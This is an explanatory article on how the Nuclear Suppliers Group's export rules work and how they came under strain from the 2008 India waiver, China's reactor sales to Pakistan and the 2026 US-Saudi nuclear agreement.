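# Strains on the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the 2008 India waiver, China's reactor sales to Pakistan and India's blocked membership

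## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules worked before 2008

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary group of governments that agree on guidelines for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology. Seven governments founded it in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. The guidelines are meant to let countries buy reactors and fuel for peaceful use without helping any of them make nuclear weapons.

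Three disputes have strained the group. In September 2008 it exempted India from its main rule on safeguards, a decision usually called the waiver. China, which joined in 2004, has sold Pakistan power reactors, arguing that the deal predates its membership. Since 2016 the members have failed to agree on India's application to join. All three disputes concern a few paragraphs of the guidelines and the consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision.

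### From the Indian test to the Warsaw rule

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. CIRUS was not under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, explains that this was partly because Canada and India had agreed the transfer before the agency existed.

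The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already obliged its parties to attach safeguards to their nuclear exports, but neither India nor France, a major exporter, had joined it. Some suppliers were meeting in the Zangger Committee, which interprets the treaty's export clause, but France would not work through a body tied to the treaty. In July 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his policy planners came up with the idea of a separate meeting of suppliers. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven began meeting in London in 1975.

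The suppliers agreed quickly on most of the conditions of sale and on a trigger list of nuclear items whose export requires safeguards in the receiving country. They split over whether safeguards should cover only the items sold or all of the country's nuclear activities, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. If safeguards cover only imports, a country can run a foreign reactor under inspection and make bomb material in another plant that no inspector visits.

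By Stewart's account, British officials estimated in 1975 that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. France refused. It considered linking export policy to the NPT discriminatory and preferred to judge sales case by case. Britain explored a compromise that would place safeguards on any plant handling safeguarded material, but the United States doubted that it would work. The guidelines that the IAEA published for the group in February 1978, as INFCIRC/254, omitted full-scope safeguards. By then the full group had stopped meeting, and it did not meet again until March 1991.

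By 1991, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme had created support for tighter controls, and France had decided to join the NPT. In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, 27 governments adopted the rule that France had blocked. The rule, set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards Adopted by the Adherents to the Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines* (1992), made full-scope safeguards a condition for any trigger list export to a "non-nuclear-weapon State". The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) publicly described it as covering "all significant, new nuclear exports" to such states. The NPT's parties endorsed the same policy at their 1995 conference, which gave it the backing of many more governments than the NSG had members.

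### Guidelines without a treaty

No treaty created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), so it officially refers to "participating governments", although most writers call them members. There were 45 around the time of the waiver, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Suppliers Group & Regimes*, a US government page. Iceland, Mexico and Serbia have since joined, bringing the number to 48. They make the group's decisions at an annual plenary. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna receives and distributes its papers.

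The guidelines take effect through national law. A company that wants to export a reactor applies to its own government for a licence, and that government decides under whatever rules it has enacted to carry out the guidelines. The members' background paper, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that the group takes no collective decisions on licences. The group has no court to interpret the guidelines and no inspectors of its own, since the IAEA carries out inspections in the buyer's country. It also has no scale of penalties for members that break the guidelines. The guidelines call only for penalties in each member's own export law.

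Some of this was deliberate. French officials said in 1975 that they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Stewart notes that each ally in CoCom could veto the others' exports. France also refused at the outset to create institutions to formalise what the suppliers agreed.

The guidelines did affect exports. Governments wrote them into licensing law and into their supply agreements with buyers, and according to the members' background paper, almost all refusals of export licences concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The difficulty arises when a member government itself wants a sale that the guidelines seem to forbid. This problem came up at a 2011 workshop that included officials from 30 member governments. Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade, reports in *The Future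 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2011) that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce, yet many of those present saw little benefit in making the NSG a more formal organisation.

### Why India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states

The Warsaw rule applies to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, a term from the NPT. Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Under the treaty, every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. This includes India, which first tested in 1974, and Pakistan, which first tested in 1998.

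India and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, but its definition of a nuclear-weapon state still affects them because it binds the countries that might sell to them. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to "any non-nuclear-weapon State" without safeguards, and "any" includes states outside the treaty. The NSG uses the term in the same way. Its background paper attributes the 1974 explosion to a non-nuclear-weapon state and the May 1998 tests to two such states, without naming either country.

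As worded, Article III.2 requires safeguards only on the nuclear material involved in a sale, so a supplier could sell India a reactor if the IAEA safeguarded the fuel that went through it. The 1992 rule was far stricter. It would have required India and Pakistan to open all their nuclear activities to inspection, including the plants and material that served their weapons programmes. Neither was willing, and Hibbs wrote of Pakistan's accepting such full-scope safeguards, "That will not happen." The rule names no country, but it blocked most nuclear trade with both.

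China, with an arsenal of its own, faced no such condition as a buyer, because it had tested in 1964.

### The guidelines in force in 2008

When the members took up the Indian case in 2008, the current text was Revision 9 of INFCIRC/254/Part 1, which the IAEA had circulated in November 2007 as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil regarding Certain Member States' Guidelines* (2007). Part 1's trigger list covered reactors and their components, nuclear fuel, and plants for enrichment and reprocessing, among other things, while Part 2 of the guidelines dealt with dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Small quantities were exempt from the Part 1 rules, so a supplier could, for example, send a country up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium in a year without engaging them. Nearly every obligation in the text was worded as something suppliers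 "should" do.

Under paragraph 4(a), suppliers should transfer trigger list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state has a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force. A March 2006 revision, the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export of Nuclear Material* (2006), added terms for what happens if such an agreement ends. The buyer must promise in advance that it will then accept safeguards on everything the supplier provided and anything produced from it. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards at all, the two governments should agree on another form of verification. If the buyer rejects that verification, it should let the supplier take the items back.

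**Paragraph 4(b)**, the safety exception, allows a sale to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, when the transfer is "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and consult them "if appropriate", but it does not need their approval. The paragraph does not say who decides whether a transfer is essential, so in practice the exporting government does. The exception could cover fuel or parts for a reactor already running, but it is hard to see how it could cover a new one.

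**Paragraph 4(c)** is the grandfather clause, which protects older deals. The 1992 statement had exempted "existing agreements and contracts". By 2008 the clause had two sentences that do not match. The first exempts "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992", the date of the Warsaw decision. The second covers countries that accepted the guidelines later, for which the safeguards condition "only applies to agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence".

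The second sentence omits the word "contracts". If a country signed a broad agreement on nuclear cooperation before it joined and a contract for a particular reactor afterwards, the contract might escape the rule on a literal reading, because only the date of the agreement would matter. On a stricter reading, the clause exists to let suppliers finish what they had already promised, and a general agreement promises no particular reactor. The text does not define "agreements" or "contracts", set a time limit on the exemption, or require a new member to list the old agreements it means to rely on.

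An exempt deal must still meet some conditions. Under paragraph 4(d), the items themselves must be under IAEA safeguards, and suppliers undertake to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full-scope condition. British officials had similarly read the Warsaw decision as presuming that governments would bring existing contracts into line as soon as possible. Paragraph 10 adds a general test, which members adopted in 1994. Even if the other paragraphs permit a transfer, a supplier should authorise it only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and here too the exporting government makes that judgement itself.

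Paragraphs 6 and 7 cover enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 6, suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling these technologies and encourage buyers to accept supplier involvement or a multinational plant instead of a purely national one. Under paragraph 7, a buyer of enrichment technology should agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Neither paragraph bans such sales or lists criteria that a buyer must meet. Members tried and failed to agree on firmer rules in the early 1990s, according to Stewart, and the subject stayed on their agenda for much of the next two decades.

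Under Paragraph 16 of the guidelines, suppliers should consult promptly if any of them believes that a buyer has broken its undertakings, particularly by exploding a nuclear device or violating safeguards. Each should consider suspending its own sales in the meantime. After consulting, they "should agree on an appropriate response", which could include ending nuclear transfers to that country. The 2006 revision added that the NSG should hold an extraordinary plenary within a month if the IAEA's board finds a country in breach of its safeguards obligations. Even then, the authority to suspend trade remains with national governments and the UN Security Council. The paragraph describes only violations by buyers, and it provides only a general duty to consult when a supplier ignores the guidelines.

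### What one member can stop

Paragraph 17 requires unanimous consent for any change to the guidelines, and the group makes its other decisions by consensus too. France showed as early as 1975 that a single government could hold up the group's work, and Russia later did something similar. A US account of a plenary at which France took over the chair from Italy, published by the State Department's International Information Programs, blamed slow progress on strengthening Part 1 of the guidelines mainly on Russian opposition.

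The same veto applies to new members. A procedure the group adopted in Lucerne in 1993 requires consensus to invite a state to join, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members consider factors such as whether the state is party to the NPT or an equivalent agreement, but they must still reach consensus. The veto also applies to joint penalties, because paragraph 16 calls for an agreed response. If a buyer breaks its promises, a single member can block a joint cut-off, although every other member remains free to stop its own sales.

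Each government issues its own export licences, so other members have no vote on them. A member that objects to a sale can ask questions, protest and raise the matter at the plenary. It cannot easily obtain a ruling that the sale breaks the guidelines, because that would require a consensus that includes the seller.

Writers on AI governance treat the NSG as one precedent for controls on advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names it among the models for a proposed chip agreement. Belfield notes that existing chip controls rely on a few producer states, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. By contrast, each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

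Before 2008, a government that wanted to sell a reactor to India or Pakistan could ask the group for a new exception, which any other member could block. Or it could decide for itself that an existing exemption covered the sale, in which case it needed nobody's permission. Other members might then complain or trust the seller less, but there was no formal penalty. In 1994, soon after the Warsaw meeting, Russia was supplying enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India, although it was one of the 27 governments that had adopted the full-scope rule. Stewart cites this as a case that raised concerns about whether countries were keeping their commitments.

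## The 2008 exemption for India

In 2005 the United States set out to win India an exception to the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule. President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the plan on 18 July. Bush would ask Congress to change US law and ask other suppliers to change the group's guidelines, so that India could buy reactors and fuel. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open only the civilian plants to IAEA inspectors.

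### The bargain between Washington and New Delhi

Bush's reasons for the deal had little to do with nonproliferation. Warburg (2012) notes in *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* that few US strategists expected it to bring substantial nonproliferation benefits. Bush's advisers saw India as a democratic counterweight to China, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States wanted allies in South Asia. Indian negotiators rejected an explicit promise not to explode another device and kept many facilities off-limits to inspectors. One US negotiator told the *Washington Post* that the Indians were getting 99 per cent of what they asked for, "and still they pushed for 100".

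US law also required full-scope safeguards. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, allowed the president to waive that requirement for India once seven conditions were met, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. India had to produce a credible plan for separating its civilian and military plants, obtain the IAEA board's approval of a safeguards agreement, and make progress towards an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. Three other conditions concerned India's export controls, its support for limits on bomb material, and its support for limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. The seventh was a consensus decision by the NSG.

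Singh's government nearly fell over the deal. It depended on the votes of left-wing parties that opposed closer ties with Washington. Four of them withdrew their support in July 2008, when Singh announced that India would take its safeguards agreement to the IAEA board. The government narrowly won a confidence vote on 22 July, and the board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August, although Pakistan and several board members had expressed strong reservations.

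### Two meetings in Vienna

The United States showed NSG members a first draft of the exemption in March 2006. Under that draft, a supplier could trade with India only if it was satisfied that India was still meeting its nonproliferation and safeguards commitments. The draft the United States submitted in August 2008, after consultations with India, dropped this condition and asked members only to stay in contact and consult.

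Members discussed the proposed exemption on 21 and 22 August without reaching agreement. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said in a statement that they proposed around 50 amendments (Scoop, *US-India civil nuclear agreement*, 2008). He said New Zealand's proposals did not require India to join the NPT or the treaty banning nuclear tests.

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted nuclear trade with India to end if it tested again, and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption. Varadarajan (2008) reported from Vienna, in *Thirty words that saved the day*, that France and Russia also opposed an automatic cut-off because they did not want the group to force such a decision on them.

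The second meeting opened on 4 September. Two days earlier, US congressman Howard Berman had published the Bush administration's answers to questions about its policy on nuclear trade with India. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should accept weaker terms than Washington's own. Germany, which chaired the group, had been urging India for weeks to set out its nonproliferation policy in writing. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming India's voluntary moratorium on testing. It contained no new commitments, but several governments later called it decisive.

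The six still wanted a formal link between the exemption and India's promises. Norway, the Netherlands and others suggested mentioning Mukherjee's statement at the start of paragraph 3, where the members announce their policy. The final text bases that policy on India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". Argentina and Brazil obtained a further phrase, "without prejudice to national positions thereon", to protect their own position on enrichment and reprocessing. The members also agreed that they must meet if any of them called for consultations.

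Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone, and US diplomats pressed the remaining opponents through the night. When the meeting broke up at about 2 a.m. on 6 September, Austria, China, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand were still holding out. All five agreed by late morning, and the members adopted the exemption by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. One diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence" and that many delegates felt the Americans had pressured them, according to *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control.

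Congress then set aside the usual waiting period, which would have delayed a vote by at least 30 days of continuous session. The House approved the US-India agreement by 298 to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate followed by 86 to 13 on 1 October. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008.

### What China was trying to do

China could have blocked the exemption on its own, and diplomats disagreed about whether it had wanted to. For *Inscrutable Chinese Behaviour at NSG Meet in Vienna*, Varadarajan (2008) interviewed several diplomats who had been at the meeting.

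Some thought China hoped to stop the deal without taking the blame. A diplomat from one of the six said China quietly supported their proposals and then suggested many small changes, apparently to cause delay. If the talks dragged on, India might walk away. Late on 5 September the Chinese delegates said they needed instructions from Beijing. Other delegates doubted this, since it was already 8 a.m. in Beijing when the meeting adjourned. China also proposed wording that would let "other states", meaning Pakistan, seek a similar exemption. Nearly every member, including the six, opposed it.

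Others thought China was annoyed rather than obstructive. One European envoy called its interventions "careful and moderate". On this account, the United States had concentrated on the six and neglected to consult China, which held out for a few hours in protest. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said that China had settled its policy long before and had told India of its support before the group reached consensus. China had indeed told India beforehand, but it gave its assent only on the final morning.

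The late assent and the many small amendments suggest that China was at least willing to see the deal delayed, but not that it would have vetoed it alone. The harshest account came from a diplomat whose government had just abandoned its demands, and all the diplomats spoke anonymously.

### What the waiver allows

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) set out the terms in a short statement, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/734. Paragraph 1 gives the members' reasons, including India's energy needs.

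Paragraph 2 lists the steps that India had "voluntarily taken". India had decided to separate its civilian facilities and place them under safeguards, and had committed to an Additional Protocol covering them. It was refraining from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not have it. It had set up national export controls and committed to follow the NSG's guidelines. It was continuing its moratorium on nuclear testing and was ready to work towards a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons.

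India could call the exemption unconditional because the members only "have taken note" of these steps. But paragraph 3 bases the new policy on them, so critics could argue that the exemption depends on India keeping its commitments.

Paragraph 3(a) of the waiver allows members to sell India trigger list items despite paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the guidelines, provided the sales are for peaceful purposes and for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. It does not limit the number of reactors or the amount of fuel. Paragraph 3(b) makes the same exception for dual-use goods. The rest of the guidelines still apply, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7.

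The other clauses are procedural. Members must tell one another at each plenary which trigger list exports to India they have approved. The chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, but India has no vote on them. Under paragraph 3(e), if any member thinks that circumstances require consultations, the members "will meet, and then act in accordance with paragraph 16".

### If India tested a weapon

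If India exploded a nuclear device, any one of the 48 members could call for consultations under paragraph 3(e), and the others would have to meet. They would then try to agree on a response under paragraph 16 (renumbered as 17 by 2016), such as ending nuclear transfers to India.

A joint cut-off requires consensus, so one supplier with contracts to protect could block it. Indian officials told Varadarajan that the phrase "without prejudice to national positions" would make it easier for friendly governments to refuse to join one. According to India's foreign ministry, an agreement that India and Russia initialled in December 2009 provides for Russian fuel supplies to continue even if the agreement itself ends.

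New Zealand said on the day of the vote that an Indian nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void", and Ireland and Japan made similar statements. Each of these countries can stop its own exports if India tests, but it cannot make Russia or France do the same, because the waiver contains no clause that ends trade automatically.

US law is stricter, requiring US nuclear trade with India to stop after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervenes, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate rejected an amendment restating this policy after the bill's managers called it unnecessary. Senator Richard Lugar said, "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over", referring to the US-India nuclear cooperation agreement.

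India has also prepared for a cut-off in fuel supplies. The preamble to its safeguards agreement refers to a strategic fuel reserve and to "corrective measures" if foreign supplies stop. India has not defined these measures, and some observers feared they could include withdrawing reactors from safeguards. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination override the preamble's general language.

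### What each side predicted, and what happened

Supporters argued that the old rule had kept India out of the system without getting the country to disarm. Under the deal, inspectors would have access to more Indian plants, and India would follow the suppliers' export rules. Rice called the waiver a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework".

Critics answered that India was being rewarded for export restraint it already practised in its own interest, and that it would receive a benefit other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. Iranian negotiators soon cited India's special treatment when resisting UN sanctions. India also had little uranium of its own, and its power stations and weapons programme competed for it. The critics' other main objection was that importing fuel for civilian reactors would leave more domestic uranium for bombs. Warburg notes that Indian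 supporters of the deal made the same point publicly.

The deal extended safeguards to more of India's nuclear program, but not all of it. India's separation plan placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, eight of which had not been covered before. The eight power reactors left out of the plan stayed outside safeguards, as did the fast breeder reactors, the enrichment plants and most of the reprocessing plants. India decides whether any future reactor counts as civilian. The safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009, and India committed to finish placing the 14 reactors under safeguards by 2014.

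India's Additional Protocol was narrower than the standard one. The draft that the IAEA (2009) put to its board included only the provisions of the standard text that India had accepted, such as those on providing certain information, inspectors' visas and communications. A standard protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work, which would serve little purpose in a country that openly runs a weapons programme outside safeguards.

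Fuel arrived quickly. By 2012 the French company AREVA had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, and Kazakhstan was supplying more. India had also signed cooperation agreements with Canada, Argentina, South Korea and other countries.

Reactor sales went much more slowly. AREVA signed a framework agreement for two reactors in 2010, but many steps remained before construction could begin. An Indian law of August 2010 caused much of the difficulty by making suppliers, as well as operators, liable for damage from a reactor accident. US companies had looked forward to sales worth as much as $150 billion, and India had told Washington that it intended to build at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity with them. As of September 2026, no US company had sold India a reactor, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

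The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in January 2008 and about 180 in January 2025. This growth fits the critics' prediction, but the figures do not show how much of it the waiver caused. India had some uranium of its own and kept several reactors outside safeguards, so it could have expanded its arsenal without foreign fuel, though with some loss to its power supply. Imported fuel let it avoid that loss. The growth is evidence against any hope that the deal would restrain the weapons programme, although the waiver never required India to limit it.

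### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

In 2008 the United States persuaded other members not to insist on a specific ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to India, partly because the group was already negotiating stricter rules for all buyers. Rice also promised Berman that the United States would make such a rule its "highest priority". Members had been debating the subject since the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology was exposed, and they agreed in June 2011.

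The new text, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), replaced a general call for restraint with minimum criteria. Under paragraph 6(a), a buyer must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, which excludes India. The buyer must also follow the NSG's guidelines, report effective export controls to the UN Security Council, and have no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA board. It must accept permanent safeguards on what it buys and standards for safety and physical protection.

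India protested that the change narrowed the waiver. Its external affairs minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament in August 2011 that the members had granted the exemption "knowing full well" that India was outside the NPT, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011). India understood the waiver to cover every technology that a supplier's national law allowed it to sell.

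The waiver's wording is against India here, because it leaves sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 without freezing those paragraphs as they stood in 2008. When the members tightened them, the new conditions applied to India without any change to the waiver. India's practical loss was probably small, since Ireland had said in 2008 that no member then intended to sell India such technology. India could still reprocess fuel itself. A 2010 arrangement with the United States allows it to reprocess US-origin fuel in two new plants under safeguards.

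### The US-Saudi agreement of 2026

The 2011 rule now matters for Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the NPT. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that could lead to uranium enrichment on Saudi soil. The two governments must first complete a two-year joint study. If they then agree to proceed, enrichment would begin at no more than 5 per cent, the level used in most power reactors, and could rise to 20 per cent after a second study.

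The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt an Additional Protocol. Instead, a separate US-Saudi safeguards agreement would give the IAEA extra access, including inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites used for the joint work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonproliferation organisation, asked how anyone could then be confident that Saudi Arabia had no undeclared nuclear activity elsewhere. The American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal* quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

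The rule is looser than Washington's critics suggest. They say the United States is undermining a rule that it led the way in creating, as the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026) argues. Paragraph 6(c) calls for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Saudi Arabia has, and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," other appropriate safeguards agreements approved by the IAEA board, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement". The alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants. South Africa had also resisted making the protocol a condition (Pretorius 2013). The members kept this wording in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016).

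The United States could argue that its bilateral arrangement qualifies, since the IAEA would carry it out and the board must approve it first. But "pending this" implies that the buyer is moving toward adopting an Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to do. The arrangement is also not regional, although "including" might introduce regional arrangements as an example rather than as a requirement.

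Paragraph 6(a) may be harder to meet. It requires the buyer to follow the NSG's guidelines and to have reported that it is implementing effective export controls. According to a US government assessment quoted by the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations".

Other parts of the plan fit the guidelines better. The 20 per cent ceiling matches paragraph 7, and the United States would withhold centrifuge designs, as the same paragraph recommends. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the technology.

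The 2011 rule applies when a supplier authorises a transfer, so signing the agreement did not itself break it. But approving an enrichment plant while Saudi Arabia still lacked an Additional Protocol and adequate export controls would be very hard to reconcile with the rule. Hibbs (2018) had judged in *Riyadh's Uranium Enrichment Option* that the guidelines did not explicitly disqualify Saudi Arabia, but that no responsible supplier would sell it enrichment technology without a protocol. Hibbs advised Washington to insist on the protocol and drop its demand for a permanent Saudi ban on enrichment, but Washington dropped both demands.

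AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published on 3 December 2026, forecast that the agreement would enter into force later that month. Any decision on an enrichment plant would come after the two-year study. The NSG guidelines would then require the United States to consult the other members before beginning a transfer, but not to obtain their consent.

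## China's reactor sales to Pakistan

China joined the NSG in late May 2004, a few weeks after agreeing to build Pakistan a second power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province. It had already built one there. The members let the second go ahead because the deal came before China's entry. China has since sold Pakistan five more reactors without asking the group for an exemption.

### What China told the members in 2004

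China had stayed out of the NSG for years because of its supply to Chashma. In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee. China chose the committee, which did not require full-scope safeguards, because it was then supplying Chashma 1. John Wolf, a US assistant secretary of state, gave this account to Congress on 18 May 2004, in a hearing published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). By 2002 China was asking how the NSG handled existing contracts, and in late 2003 its officials in Vienna asked the Americans how the grandfather clause worked. China applied to join in January 2004 and on 4 May agreed to supply Chashma 2, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*.

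At the hearing, Congressman Tom Lantos warned that China might later justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted written details of the Chashma contract before the NSG admitted China. Wolf replied that China had promised to give the NSG details of Chashma 2, and that Washington had asked about any other projects China wanted to exempt. As far as Wolf knew, China had not yet answered. Congressman Gary Ackerman asked whether Wolf had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he knew of no US request to see it. The NSG admitted China about a week later.

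The NSG has not published what China then told the members. According to people who were there, cited by Hibbs (2011) in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, China listed the goods it still had to deliver under its old agreement with Pakistan and said it had no intention of selling power reactors beyond Chashma 1 and 2. In Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese Chashma Poker Chip?* (2013), Hibbs gave a weaker version, in which China told members that the agreement "did not expressly commit China" to supply more. Neither version amounts to a promise never to sell another reactor.

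Horner's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead* cites several accounts that the group accepted Chashma 2 on the understanding that later power reactors would not qualify. *Corker Opening Statement at Hearing on Renewal of U.S.-China Civil Nuclear Agreement* (Corker, 2015) quotes a 2015 US government assessment that referred to "Chinese commitments made when it joined the NSG". These accounts date from after the dispute over the sales began, and the US government was a party to that dispute.

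A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Beijing, *PRC/Pakistan* (2006), gives earlier evidence. In August 2006, two years after China joined the NSG, a US diplomat asked Wang Xilin, a Chinese foreign ministry official, about Pakistani press reports of new reactors. Wang called the reports "nonsense" and said that China would strictly follow its obligations as an NSG member. But he said only that China had no such plans at the time.

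### The seven reactors

China supplied all six of Pakistan's operating power reactors and is building a seventh.

| Reactor | Contract | Construction began | Connected to grid | Capacity (megawatts) | Contract before China joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1991 | 1990s | 2000 | about 300 | Yes |
| Chashma 2 | May 2004 | mid-2000s | 2011 | about 300 | Yes, by a few weeks |
| Chashma 3 | between 2008 and 2010 | 2011 | by 2017 | about 320 | No, but China cites a 2003 contract |
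| Chashma 4 | between 2008 and 2010 | 2011 | 2017 | about 320 | No, but China cites a 2003 contract |
| Karachi 2 | by October 2013 | 2015 | 2021 | 1,161 | No |
| Karachi 3 | by October 2013 | 2016 | 2022 | 1,161 | No |
| Chashma 5 | June 2023 | December 2024 | expected September 2030 | 1,200 | No |

Sources disagree about when China agreed to sell Chashma 3 and 4. The 2015 US assessment dated the agreement to 2008, according to Rediff (2016), while Patil (2015) dates a general agreement to 2009. In July 2010, The Washington Times (2010) reported a signed deal worth $2.4 billion. All these dates fall well after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On the Karachi pair, *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules* (Curtis, 2013) noted in October 2013 that China had agreed to supply two more reactors despite objections from the United States and others.

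China and Pakistan first signed a cooperation agreement on Chashma 5 in November 2017. The project stalled under Pakistan's next government, and the two countries concluded the $4.8 billion deal in June 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*. Pakistan's regulator issued a construction licence on 26 December 2024, and builders poured the first concrete four days later. They lifted the inner dome onto the containment building in November 2026. Pakistan expects the plant to start generating power in September 2030, although its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, hopes it will start sooner, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026).

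Chinese credit has made the purchases possible. Sharad Joshi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites a report of soft loans for up to 82 per cent of the cost of Chashma 3 and 4. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) is financing 85 per cent of the construction of Chashma 5, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*.

### Does the grandfather clause cover them?

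For countries that join late, the clause applies the full-scope safeguards rule only to agreements "drawn up after their date of adherence". China's claim therefore depends on which agreement counts, and its defenders and critics have pointed to several.

The oldest agreement dates from the mid-1980s. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* describes a 1985 accord, while Patil describes a general agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation that the two governments signed on 15 September 1986. These are probably the same agreement. The agreement has no end date, and Wang told the US embassy in 2006 that Chashma 2 was proceeding under it.

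A literal reading of the clause could exempt anything China sells under the 1986 agreement, because the agreement predates 2004. That reading would cover any number of reactors, anywhere in Pakistan, for as long as the agreement lasts, so the rule China accepted in 2004 would never apply to its reactor trade with Pakistan. Wolf told Congress that the clause allowed for "the completion of agreements and contracts" from before membership, and an open-ended promise to cooperate has no point at which it is complete. The undertaking to move to full-scope safeguards as early as possible is also hard to reconcile with new orders decades later.

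China's conduct in 2004 also counts against the literal reading. If the 1986 agreement covered every future sale, China did not need to sign the Chashma 2 deal before joining or promise the members details of it. However, China may just have been cautious, because the clause was ambiguous and a signed contract was safer.

The 1991 contract covered Chashma 1, which has been running since 2000, and does nothing for later reactors.

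The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010) reported that China cited a 2003 contract when it confirmed the sale of Chashma 3 and 4 in September 2010. A 2003 contract that named those two reactors would satisfy even a strict reading of the clause. But Wang's 2006 denial is hard to reconcile with such a contract, and by March 2011 China had still not given the NSG the details Washington had requested. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*, the Arms Control Association argued that members understood the 2003 exemption to cover only the two reactors sold before China joined. The 2003 document may have been a step towards the Chashma 2 deal of the following May. Rediff (2013) noted that it was still unclear how many reactors that deal included.

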